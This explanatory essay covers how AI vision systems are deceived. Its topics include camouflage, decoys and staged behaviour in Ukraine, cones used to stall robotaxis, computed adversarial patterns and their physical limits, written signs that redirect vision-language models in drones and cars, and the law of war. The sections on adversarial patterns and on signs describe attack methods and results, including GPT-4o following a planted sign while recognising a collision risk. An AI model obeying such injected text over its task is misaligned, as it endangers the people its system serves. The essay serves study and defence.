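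Ukraine could also train its drones to look for the stripes. Hardly anything else on the battlefield looks like them, so a striped vehicle would almost certainly be Russian. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) reports that even one of the Russian bloggers who published the pictures thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern drones.

Humphreys says any particular paint job has a "brief shelf life", because once Ukraine has retrained its classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, Russia has to find a new pattern and the cycle starts again. Brave1's spokesperson described a similar contest, in which Russian forces constantly test new camouflage and Ukrainian developers adapt to it. Soldiers paint these patterns by eye, but researchers can also compute patterns to deceive a particular model, which the next section covers.

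### Dummies worth shooting at

A decoy works by resembling the training data, whereas stripes and somersaults work by differing from it. US military doctrine, quoted in Finabel (2025), defines a decoy as an imitation "intended to deceive enemy surveillance devices or mislead enemy evaluation". The definition covers both a detector that labels a rubber tank "tank" and an analyst who decides that a tank battalion has arrived.

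In November 2026, Russian forces set up mannequins in military clothing along roads in occupied Ukraine to look like the mobile teams that shoot down drones. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports this from footage on the Telegram channel Exilenova+, whose analysts said the dummies were "likely" meant to fool drones that find and attack targets by themselves. Miller's *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026) covers similar dummies in trenches. The footage is reasonable evidence that the dummies exist, but the analysts are guessing what they were meant to fool. They could also be meant to fool a tired human operator looking at a small screen.

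The one claim of success comes from TASS, the Russian state news agency, which has an obvious interest in making it. Lenta.ru's *Российский военный спасся от десятков дронов ВСУ благодаря одному предмету* (2026) repeats the agency's story that a soldier survived an attack by more than 30 drones with the help of a mannequin. The article gives no independent confirmation of the number of drones or the mannequin's part in his survival, and it does not establish that software chose the targets.

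A mannequin needs to match only what the sensor measures. An ordinary camera records shape and colour, so a uniform on a stand may be enough. A thermal camera would show an unheated dummy at the temperature of the surrounding air. Brüggmann (2026) writes in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* that the better inflatable vehicles now imitate the heat and radio emissions of real ones and can deceive radar. Customs records suggest that Russia has imported about €110 million worth of inflatable aircraft, tanks, guns and launchers, mostly from China.

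Russia's decoy drones show how little a copy may need to resemble the original. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes two models, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly back to its source. This makes the decoy look enough like an armed Shahed attack drone on radar that defenders have to treat it as a threat. A foam drone may work well at ten kilometres even though it would not fool anyone at ten metres. This deception works on the same principle as deceiving a camera, although it targets radar.

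Engineers can't always make a detector better at both finding hidden soldiers and ignoring decoys. Lowering its threshold, so that it reports anything even vaguely like a soldier, would help it find a Marine behind a tree but would also make it report more mannequins. Raising the threshold would do the reverse. To improve on both, the detector needs evidence that separates soldiers from dummies, such as body heat or several minutes of movement.

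### A real tank that never fired

A decoy can also mislead people who have identified it correctly. Oleksii Falin, a spokesman for Ukraine's 42nd Brigade, described how Russian forces camouflaged a damaged tank to look like the one that had been firing at Ukrainian positions. The working tank was in a separate shelter nearby, under much better camouflage. A classifier could have correctly labelled the damaged vehicle "tank", and an observer could still have wrongly concluded that it had fired the shots.

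In the same article, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)*, Falin explains that after an attack, drone operators search the area the fire came from and may stop when they find a weapon there. Russian forces therefore leave a dummy launcher where the operators will find it and hide the real weapon nearby. Like raised hands at the checkpoint, an exposed launcher stops being good evidence once the enemy puts it there on purpose.

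Staged behaviour can mislead an observer about a plan, not just an object. In January 1991, before the ground war against Iraq, the US-led coalition wanted Saddam Hussein to expect a landing on the coast of Kuwait. It broadcast fake radio traffic, massed inflatable decoys, rehearsed landings from the sea and deliberately leaked some of its signals. According to an account in Small Wars Journal (2025), Saddam already expected a direct assault on Kuwait, and the planners used this. They were following Magruder's Principle, which holds that it is easier to maintain an opponent's existing belief than to change it.

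A vision system could have mislabelled the inflatable decoys, but the rehearsals were real. A perfect system watching the coast would have correctly reported landing craft and troops practising an assault, and that report would have strengthened Saddam's mistaken belief. More images of the exercise would not have helped him, because the coalition was staging it for him to see. The soldier who strolls ahead of his pursuers stages his behaviour in the same way, on a smaller scale.

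Small units are getting more encouragement to deceive. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that drones, satellites and radio detectors have made it nearly impossible for small units to rely on hiding, so they should try to control what the enemy sees. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Army's new concept of operations makes deception a primary task of its uncrewed vehicles.

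### The call from Kotlyne

Staged behaviour can also make an enemy reveal himself. Édouard Maurin was working in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk on the night of 5 January 2025. Some of the men were due to occupy a trench at the nearby village of Kotlyne the next day, but nobody in the command post knew whether Ukrainian or Russian soldiers held it. They knew the Russians were listening to their radio, so Maurin, on instructions, called the command centre, pretended to be in the trench and asked for help.

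Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two white silhouettes and a third, unarmed person coming out of a bunker. They began to search the trench. Maurin concluded that the Russians had intercepted the call and sent the two soldiers holding the position to check on it, apparently with a prisoner.

The command post could not have answered its question from the camera alone, because a white silhouette in a thermal picture can be a soldier of either side. The timing provided the missing evidence. Russian soldiers who heard that a Ukrainian was in their trench had a good reason to come out and look for him. Ukrainian soldiers in the same trench would more probably have answered the call or stayed where they were. By making the call, Maurin's unit created a situation in which the two sides were likely to behave differently.

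The conclusion was still partly a guess, because the third person might have been an unarmed Russian, which is presumably why Maurin writes "apparently". But the unit learned, while risking almost nothing, that it should not send its men to the trench as if friendly troops held it. Maurin says his side later used similar tricks to pretend to hold positions while it evacuated survivors elsewhere.

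The Kotlyne call, which Maurin describes from first-hand experience, fooled people. He wants armies to deceive automated targeting as well, by feeding false signals into the sensors and software that detect and classify targets. He writes, "The effect on automated classifiers is my proposal, not an observed result". The proposal is plausible, but Maurin discloses that he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in it.

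### Stopping a robotaxi

Civilians have controlled machines more cheaply, with traffic cones. In July 2023, members of Safe Street Rebel, a group of anonymous activists in San Francisco, ran up to driverless taxis and put cones on their bonnets. The cars flashed their lights and stopped moving, KQED reported. According to Mission Local, both Waymo's and Cruise's taxis treated cones as a sure sign of an emergency.

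A man in Denver has been targeting Waymo's taxis since the company started service there in September 2026. Tangermann (2026) describes in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* how he pulls his Toyota in front of a taxi, traps it with cones and throws eggs at it. Stumpf puts the number of incidents at about 30 in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. The man's car is registered to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, one of Waymo's competitors. This suggests a motive, but nobody has established one, so people too have to infer his purpose from his behaviour.

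Tangermann says in one place that the cars interpret cones as no-go zones and in another that protesters use cones to block the cameras. These are different tricks, because a cone over a camera hides the road, while a cone in front of the car is an object the software can recognise. The cones around the taxis in Denver fit the no-go explanation better.

A person can also stop a robotaxi without any equipment. In 2024, a man stood in front of a Waymo at a red light in San Francisco while he asked the passenger, Amina, for her phone number. Another man joined him. KQED reported that she asked them to move, and The Autopian noted that the car was behaving more or less as expected, since a driverless car should stop when someone stands in front of it.

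In all of these cases the labels may have been correct. The cone was a cone and the man was a person in the road. The deceiver or bully exploits a rule of caution, which tells the car to stop because stopping for no reason costs much less than driving into a real danger. The car should stop whenever

chance of danger × harm from driving on > cost of stopping

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cone in 100 marks a real danger, and that driving into a danger is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop. The expected harm of driving on is then 0.01 × 10,000, or 100 times the harm of a needless stop, so the car should stop even though 99 cones out of 100 are pranks. Better evidence about purpose would change that decision only if it could reduce the chance of danger below one in 10,000.

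When a person is in the road, knowing his purpose might not change whether the car should stop. Amina knew what the men wanted, and the car still couldn't drive into them. Recognising harassment could help in other ways, such as by prompting the car to call for help sooner or back away when the road behind is clear. An empty taxi also has to wait for somebody to move a cone that a human driver could get out and move.

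Waymo's cars are already sometimes not cautious enough. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger describes how his taxi drove through the cones of a highway construction zone and then sped up. Making the cars less cautious would probably lead to fewer successful pranks but more rides like this one.

Waymo can afford, for now, to keep a cautious rule and put up with the eggs. It told reporters that the Denver incidents had cost it about $2,000 in total, and its cars drive about four million miles a week. An army whose enemy has found a way to stop its vehicles is in a much worse position, because the enemy will probably attack the stopped vehicles with weapons.

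### What each side pays

Maurin suggests measuring a deception's success by whether the enemy spends more on dealing with it than the deceiver spent on it, and by whether it gives the deceiver more freedom to act. Decoy drones illustrate the first measure most clearly. He puts the price of a Gerbera or Parodiya below $10,000 and says a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. He also cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in Russian attacks.

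Defenders who know the proportion of decoys still don't know which drones to ignore. In a hypothetical attack by 100 drones, 50 are armed and the rest are decoys. Each armed drone that gets through does $400,000 of damage, and interceptors never miss. The defenders have a classifier that correctly labels 90% of armed drones and 90% of decoys. The table shows the total cost to the defenders, including interceptors and damage.

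| What the defenders do | Interceptors at $300,000 each | Interceptors at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot at nothing | $20 million | $20 million |
| Shoot at every drone | $30 million | $0.25 million |
| Shoot only at drones that the classifier labels "armed" | $17 million | $2.1 million |

With expensive interceptors, shooting at everything costs more than letting the drones through, and the classifier makes the defence worthwhile. With cheap interceptors, the defenders should ignore the classifier and shoot at everything, because each armed drone that it mislabels costs far more than the shots it saves. The $2,500 price comes from Maurin, who gives it for the Sting, an interceptor drone that Ukraine uses. He says that Ukraine developed cheaper interceptors because it was spending expensive missiles on cheap decoys.

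The calculation leaves out the people the armed drones would kill, and that an army can run out of interceptors. It also doesn't apply directly to ground targets. Shooting down a foam drone wastes an interceptor, but an army that attacks everything that looks like a soldier will kill farmers as well as destroy mannequins.

On the ground, too, the deceiver often spends less than the attacker. MiGFlug's *Russia Paints Its Trucks Like Zebras to Beat AI Drones* puts the price of a Hornet drone at about $6,000, though a company blog is a weak source for this. A mannequin in an old uniform must cost a small fraction of that, and it may take up an operator's attention even if no drone attacks it. But the deceiver's costs rise as the enemy adds sensors. A dummy vehicle that must look right, give off heat and send out radio signals is more expensive than a painted sheet of plywood, and somebody has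 to set it up and keep it running within reach of enemy drones.

Engineers usually respond to a familiar trick by retraining the system. Maurin also hypothesises that a new decoy may work at first, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as fake. Retraining works only if the engineers have enough correctly labelled examples and the sensors can detect a difference between the decoy and the real object.

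Striped trucks meet all these conditions. People can easily recognise them in photographs, and engineers can digitally add stripes to existing pictures of trucks. A model trained on thousands of patterns might learn to rely less on paint and more on shape, much as action classifiers relied less on the background after training on people pasted into random scenes. Newdick cautions that nobody knows how hard it would be to handle an endless supply of new patterns. Moore worried that programmers could spend a lot of time on one pattern and gain very little once the next one appeared.

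Retraining can also create new errors. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, said in an article republished by Modern Ghana that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag similar ones, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. If Ukrainian drones learned to target stripes, Russia could also paint stripes on wrecks as decoys.

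Dummies are harder to train against because engineers need to find out which targets were dummies. Strike footage may reveal this, for example when a "tank" deflates. But if a dummy and a real vehicle look the same to every sensor on the drone, more labelled examples will not help the model tell them apart, and the army needs other evidence, such as whether the vehicle ever leaves tracks.

Retraining helps least with staged behaviour. A coalition stages a false landing once in a war, so there are few examples to train on, and the correct label is available only after the real attack. People can learn from a single trick, but the lesson can lead them into a different mistake. After Kotlyne, the Russians could have told their men to stay in the bunker whenever they overheard a Ukrainian calling for help from the Russians' own trench. That order would be wrong if the next caller really was in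 the trench.

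## Computed patterns and written words that mislead vision systems

The Russian crews who paint stripes on trucks have to guess what will confuse a drone's software, but someone with a copy of the software, or of a similar model, can calculate it. An *adversarial pattern* is a change to an image or object, computed against a model, that causes a wrong output. These patterns can be very effective in digital tests but work poorly on a real vehicle. Written words in a scene can also mislead models that can read.

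### Small changes that add up

Training adjusts a network's settings to reduce a penalty for wrong answers. As MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) explains, the same kind of calculation works on the picture. The attacker leaves the settings alone and works out which changes to the pixels would produce a wrong answer. Usually the aim is the smallest change that does this, or the change of limited size that raises the penalty most:

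maximise penalty(x + δ, correct label), where every δᵢ is between −ε and +ε

Here x is the original picture, δᵢ is the change to pixel i, and ε is the most that any pixel may change.

A very simple detector shows why tiny changes to a picture can be enough to mislead a vision system. Suppose it receives a grey picture of the soldier on the road, 224 × 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. A total above zero means "person" and one below zero means "empty road". To keep the arithmetic easy, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01. For this picture the total is 4, which corresponds to 98% confidence in "person".

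An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, and a person would be unlikely to notice any of them. But the picture has 50,176 pixels, so together the changes lower the total by 5.02, to −1.02. Confidence in "person" drops to 27%, so the detector reports an empty road.

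If the attacker changed every pixel by the same amount but chose lighter or darker at random, most of the changes would cancel out.

| Pixels in the picture | Shift from computed changes | Typical shift from random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50,176 | 5.02 | 0.02 |

A computed pattern shifts a detector's output in proportion to the number of pixels, while random noise shifts it only in proportion to the square root of that number. A detector can therefore work well despite ordinary camera noise and still fail when someone computes a pattern of the same strength to mislead it.

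A real network is more complicated than one weighted sum, but it often behaves roughly like one when the changes are small. In place of the weights, the attacker uses the *gradient*, which gives the rate at which the penalty would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The *fast gradient sign method* changes every pixel by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the penalty:

δᵢ = ε × (+1 or −1, the sign of the gradient for pixel i)

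Christian Szegedy and others reported in 2013 that changes too small for people to see could make a neural network give wrong answers. They found these changes by a slow search. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and others published the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one step. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short history of both methods and their successors.

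Changing every pixel requires access to the picture after the camera has taken it. A soldier on a road doesn't have that access, but he can change what is in front of the camera. Attackers in his position usually give up on making the change invisible and put a strong, often garish pattern on one area, such as a shirt or the roof of a car.

### What a printed pattern has to survive

Early adversarial examples often failed when the viewing angle or distance changed. Researchers at MIT therefore computed a surface pattern for a 3D-printed turtle that would fool a vision model, on average, across many simulated angles and distances. MIT Technology Review reported that a model labelled the turtle "rifle" as the researchers turned it through 360 degrees and flipped it over.

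A pattern that has to work in every view is weaker than one made for a single picture. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the difference on 24 simulated pictures of vehicles seen from almost directly above. The model had to mark which pixels belonged to a vehicle. Patterns computed separately for each picture succeeded on all 24, while a single pattern computed for all vehicles and views succeeded on 10. An attacker cannot reprint a car's roof for every frame, so reporting only the results for separately computed patterns would overstate the threat.

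A camera records less of a pattern's detail from farther away. In one worked example, each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal two metres wide is only about 36 pixels across. If one pixel covers both a patch that should be lighter and a neighbouring patch that should be darker, it records their average and the two changes cancel. In simulation, one printable pattern succeeded against 69% of vehicles at 19 to 30 metres, 18% at 30 to 40 metres and 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

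The viewing angle matters about as much. The same pattern succeeded 29% of the time when the camera was within 10 degrees of directly overhead, and never when it was more than 60 degrees away. Success varied less with the light, from 11% to 17% across morning, midday and evening. Bad weather may matter more, because *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports that fog and rain obscure the features that a vehicle's camouflage depends on.

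Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, so Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a colour chart to find which colours their printer could reproduce, then computed a pattern using only those. The restriction made the pattern more effective against three of six models of one type, and less effective against some others. The researchers tested several explanations, but neither the number of colours nor their vividness accounted for the result.

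### The Jeep and the drone

An attacker may also not know which model the enemy uses. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much this weakens an attack. They trained a simple classifier that correctly classified about 73% of a set of small pictures, then attacked it with different amounts of knowledge about how it worked.

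| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's settings | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the model could train a substitute, use it to compute changes to an image, and still do nearly as much damage as an attacker who knew the model. Keeping a model secret therefore gives limited protection, at least when the model is a simple classifier and the attacker can alter every pixel.

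The researchers then tested the idea outdoors by driving a Jeep around a remote property with foliage, buildings and high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They computed the patterns with full knowledge of the three detectors, to give the attacker every advantage. Pasting the patterns into pictures digitally reduced detection to nearly zero. When the researchers printed the patterns and attached them to the Jeep, the patterns sometimes stopped the detectors from locating it correctly, for example by making one Jeep look like two objects. This effect disappeared once the drone was above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

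Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding objects with computed patterns poses less risk to military systems than academic research implies, and that cheaper methods without such patterns often work better. They estimated that a pattern might have to be the size of a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft watch. They add that even a pattern that worked in 99% of frames would let the detector identify a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds in video shot at 30 frames a second. Those detections are enough for software to plot the vehicle's route.

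That last calculation gives an average. If the successful detections came in bursts, the gaps between them could be much longer, and some newer patterns are designed to cause this. The field test also had weaknesses. None of the three detectors had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep as a building even without a pattern. The study tested only hiding, not whether a computed pattern could make an empty field look full of tanks.

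### Newer tests on people and vehicles

The strongest physical results since then involve people close to a camera. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, printed a pattern on clothing and filmed people indoors and outdoors with cameras three and five metres above the ground. The detector found people in plain clothing essentially every time. It found people in the patterned clothing 9% of the time when they stood still, 16% when they ran and 36% when they walked.

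The researchers got these results by testing the pattern on the same small detector they had computed it against. Patterns made for two older detectors had almost no effect from some angles behind the wearer. In digital tests, patterns made for detectors in the YOLO family succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time against a detector with a different design, and a recent YOLO model still found 92% of people when the pattern had been made for a very old one. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers were much easier to attack without inside knowledge, so neither set of numbers is a reliable guide to an unfamiliar system.

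The effect of the patterned clothing also depends on how the software tracks a person after detection. One tracker relies on a detector in every frame, and in simulated video the clothing raised its failure rate from 8% to 89%. Another matches the person's appearance from frame to frame, and its failure rate rose only from 5% to 6%. This kind of tracker still needs somebody, or another program, to pick out the person at the start.

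Other tests show how short the distances often are. Yan and colleagues tested a patch on volunteers at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, and treated 1.5 metres as long range. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a car drove towards a person with a pattern printed on a sheet of A4 paper. A small detector missed the person for more than two seconds, from when the car was less than four metres away until it reached them. With blank paper, the detector's confidence stayed above 0.9, which is good evidence that the pattern caused the misses. But the car was moving at little more than walking pace, since it took more than two seconds to cover less than four metres.

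Patterns usually become less effective as the camera moves back. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that a detector's average precision, a standard measure of its accuracy, rose from 60% to 85% as the distance to a printed pattern increased from zero to nine metres. The trend isn't perfectly regular, because people are harder to detect from farther away even without a pattern. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found both effects and describes physical patterns' performance as erratic.

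For vehicles seen from above, the newest test found no effect. Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to about 20 to 50 metres for real ones. The decal did not hide the vehicle in any of the 21 pairs of photographs. A decal that worked 13.3% of the time would still fail 21 times in a row about 5% of the time, so the test rules out only higher success rates at the usual level of confidence. It does not rule out the rate of about 12% that the researchers' simulation had predicted. The decal did hide the vehicle in one photograph taken from closer than the test's set range.

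They also tested whether an ordinary object of the same size would work as well, since any sticker on a roof hides some of the car. Against object detectors in simulation, hiding part of the car accounted for between half and nine-tenths of their patterns' apparent success. A study that compares a patterned car only with a bare one can therefore attribute to the pattern's design an effect that a plain sheet of paper would also have had.

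Some physical evidence points the other way. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), computed camouflage projected onto model cars clearly lowered the detector's confidence. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reproduces outdoor results from a 2022 study by Du and others, who filmed real cars from about 40 metres up. Large printed patterns on the roof reduced the detector's score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. RAND's figure of 100 feet is therefore not fixed, and a bigger pattern or a sharper camera would change it. But patterns laid around the car, which work best in Woo and Lee's digital tests, did worse outdoors than those on the roof, so the digital tests did not reliably predict which pattern to print.

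### Words on objects

Written words don't have most of these problems. People design letters to be legible from a distance, in poor light and in cheap print, and a model that can read has already learned to recognise them.

In the best-known early case, from 2021, Gabriel Goh and others stuck handwritten labels on objects and found that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, tended to classify an object as whatever its label named. Nothing in CLIP's training separates a picture of a thing from a picture of its name. Both can match the same text, so the written word may outweigh the object's appearance.

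Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, describe this case and a later benchmark, SCAM, in which misleading handwriting lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 percentage points. They then placed misleading printed labels in a simulated home, where a household robot would see them while looking for an object. The robot was misled in 40 of 59 attempts (67.8%). It stored the false label in its map of the room, so the error persisted after the label was out of view. In many cases, the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object.

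The 67.8% comes from 59 attempts that the researchers chose from 1,199 because the robot often failed for unrelated reasons, so it is not the failure rate of household robots. They also had to add CLIP to the robot's vision system, since the original detector did not respond to text. The experiment shows that one misread label can affect the later stages of a machine that has no step for checking it.

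### Signs that redirect drones and cars

A sign can also give a false instruction or reassurance. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on systems that use a vision-language model to make decisions. One chose a roof for a drone's emergency landing, one searched for a particular police car from the air, and one decided what a self-driving car should do. The researchers needed no access to the model's internals, but they knew its task and general instructions. They designed the signs using one set of pictures and tested them on another. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

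| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a landing place | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

In the columns without a sign, InternVL2.5 often gave the attacker's answer by mistake, and in the driving task the sign raised the rate of that answer by only 18 points. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes without a sign but was much easier to redirect with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better reading, so an improvement that helps a model with real road signs can also expose it to false ones.

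The signs also worked in the physical world. A small robot car should have stopped because another vehicle was in front of it. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly directed it to go ahead 4% of the time. This rose to 88% with a printed sign on the vehicle in front and 93% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL2.5, the rate rose from 17% to 54% and 42% respectively. The signs worked far better than most printed patterns do, although the test took place in a corridor rather than on a battlefield.

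In one explanation, GPT-4o described the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision if the car moved forward, and it read the sign correctly. It still told the car to go, on the grounds that the sign suggested it was safe.

A car that ignored all writing in the scene to avoid being misled would also miss a real warning of a closed road. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) built tests around this problem in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*. The same instruction to turn can steer a car around an obstacle, refer to a car park irrelevant to the journey, or send the car off a cliff. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, making decisions for simulated robots and image-editing programs. The models failed to balance the risk of following harmful signs against the risk of ignoring useful ones. Some read the signs well but seldom acted on them, even when they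 were useful, while models with better spatial perception gave more weight to harmful signs than to helpful ones.

### A wrong label or a wrong conclusion

The soldier on the road could use any of these methods, and they would cause different errors in the system watching him.

| What the soldier does | What the software reports | Where the error arises |
|---|---|---|
| Wears a pattern computed against the detector | An empty road | In the label |
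| Wears a written label that names something else | Possibly the thing named | In the label |
| Puts up a sign with a false instruction | A soldier and a sign, both correct | In how much authority the sign receives |
| Strolls ahead of his pursuers towards an ambush | A soldier walking, which is correct | In the inference about his purpose |

When a computed pattern on a man's shirt hides him from a detector, a careful person watching the same footage would still see a man in a strange shirt, because the pattern exploits a difference between the model and people. That person might well be fooled by a staged stroll, though, because it exploits assumptions that people make and the model may share.

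A system that understood context should therefore have its best chance against patterns, provided that it doesn't rely on a detector to find people first. If it kept its own record of the scene, it could infer that a man who was at the gate a second ago is probably still nearby. It might also treat a garish shirt near a military post as suspicious, much as a guard would have treated a somersaulting Marine. But the underlying weakness would remain, because the program that interprets the context is also a neural network, and Chang and colleagues found that the models they tested were highly vulnerable to changes computed from gradients.

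Understanding the scene is not enough to protect a system from false signs. GPT-4o had recognised the danger of a collision and still followed the sign. The system also has to check who could have put the sign there and whether anything else in the scene supports it. Chang and colleagues got much better results by separating perception of the scene from the decision about what to do, and checking each sign's reliability in between. The models then kept more than 95% of the helpful signals and followed about 3% of the misleading ones. Those figures come from the researchers' own set of signs, and an attacker who knew about the check would try to write signs that passed it.

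Understanding purpose helps a vision system least when a soldier strolls to make his pursuers think he hasn't noticed them, and may even make the deception more effective. A system that outputs only "walking" gives the pursuers no reason to think he is unaware of them. A system that can recognise unsuspecting behaviour might report that he is unaware, because he is deliberately imitating that behaviour.

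## What the law of war asks a weapon to recognise

The soldier on the road might be on patrol, fleeing, fetching water, leading his pursuers into an ambush or walking over to surrender. Under the law of war, his enemy may attack him in the first four cases simply because he belongs to an armed force. Surrender would protect him, but only once he had made it clear. His purpose therefore matters less in law than it does to a commander, but where it does matter legally, misjudging it can kill someone whom nobody may attack.

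The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) issues guidance on how to apply it. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but it accepts that many of its rules bind every state as customary law, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

### Whom an army may attack

Article 48 of the Protocol sets out the principle of *distinction*, which requires armies to tell civilians from combatants at all times and to direct their operations only against military targets. Combatants are the members of a side's armed forces, apart from medical staff and chaplains. The treaty defines civilians as people who do not belong to the armed forces or a few similar groups. Anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

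The treaty sets no numerical threshold for doubt. If a weapon attacks whenever the label "combatant" has a confidence score above 0.9, its engineer chose that threshold.

Objects can be military targets because of their nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by its nature, so an accurate label is nearly enough to identify it as a target. A school qualifies only in special circumstances, such as when soldiers are firing from it, and if in doubt, the attacker must presume that it has no military use.

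Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, which interprets the treaty but does not bind states, sets three conditions for this:

- The act is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- It causes the harm directly, in one step, or is an integral part of an operation that does.
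- Its design is to support one side in the conflict by harming the other. The guidance calls this *belligerent nexus*.

An action label rarely settles whether an act meets these conditions. A civilian who drives a truckload of ammunition to guns at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, while one who drives the same load from a factory to a port is not. Experts consulted by the ICRC discussed a woman who repeatedly peeked into a building where troops were sheltering, to show attackers where the troops were. A vision system might correctly label her action "looking", but that label would not include her purpose. Refugees may block a road that an army needs without losing protection, but civilians who block it to help insurgents escape may lose theirs.

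The ICRC distinguishes the purpose of an act from the state of mind of the person who performs it. The experts agreed almost unanimously that soldiers cannot reliably determine a civilian's motives during an operation, so motives are no basis for a split-second decision. The soldiers have to judge from the woman's conduct and the circumstances whether her looking is part of an attack. It doesn't matter if she helps the attackers out of hatred, for money or because they have threatened her.

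Knowledge can still matter in extreme cases. A driver who does not know there is a remote-controlled bomb in his truck remains protected, much as Anscombe's second man at the pump does not intend to poison anyone. Soldiers watching the truck would find it very hard to tell him from a driver who knew.

A soldier is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, if he is in the enemy's power, if he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or if wounds or sickness leave him unable to defend himself. He is then protected from attack, but only while he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The protection applies even if the attacker doesn't recognise that he is out of the fight but, in the circumstances, should have.

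*Perfidy* is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting his trust in one of these protections. The treaty's examples include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status, so a soldier who dresses as a farmer to get close enough to kill commits perfidy. The treaty permits other tricks, called ruses, such as camouflage, decoys and mock operations. The striped trucks, mannequins and rehearsed landings of 1991 were therefore lawful, as is the soldier's pretence of an unsuspecting stroll.

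| Rule | What the attacker has to recognise | Whether purpose matters |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Membership of an armed force | Usually not |
| Direct participation | An act designed to help one side by harming the other | The purpose of the act matters, but private motives usually don't |
| Surrender | A clear sign that someone intends to stop fighting | Yes, but only as he expresses it |
| Wounds or sickness | Inability to fight | No, though he may be pretending |
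| Perfidy | A false claim to protection | Yes, because the intent to betray trust is part of the offence |

The definition of perfidy refers to an adversary's confidence and beliefs. If a man feigns surrender to a machine that nobody is supervising, it is unclear whose confidence he has betrayed. A lawyer could argue that the army deploying the machine trusted his surrender, or that nobody did.

### A white flag in front of a machine

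Suppose a machine guards the road with nobody supervising it, and a man comes round the bend with a white flag. The ICRC lists raising a white flag among the ways to surrender, along with putting up one's hands and throwing away one's weapons. *Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* proposes three questions for deciding whether someone has surrendered:

1. Has he done something that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight?
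2. Is it reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect the other side to notice?
3. Has he submitted unconditionally to his captor's authority?

The flag largely answers the first question. Whether the machine should notice it depends partly on its sensors, since a thermal camera cannot show that a flag is white. But an army should not be able to escape its duty to surrendering soldiers by buying cameras that miss them. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that technology can instead raise the legal standard for an attack if it makes extra precautions feasible. The question about submission is hard to answer when the machine cannot take prisoners, because the man has no captor to submit to.

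The machine's designers have to choose a rule before they know who will come round the bend.

| Rule | If the flag is sincere | If the flag is false |
|---|---|---|
| Always hold fire | The machine spares a protected person | Attackers can do as they like |
| Ignore the flag | The machine attacks a protected person | The machine stops an attacker |
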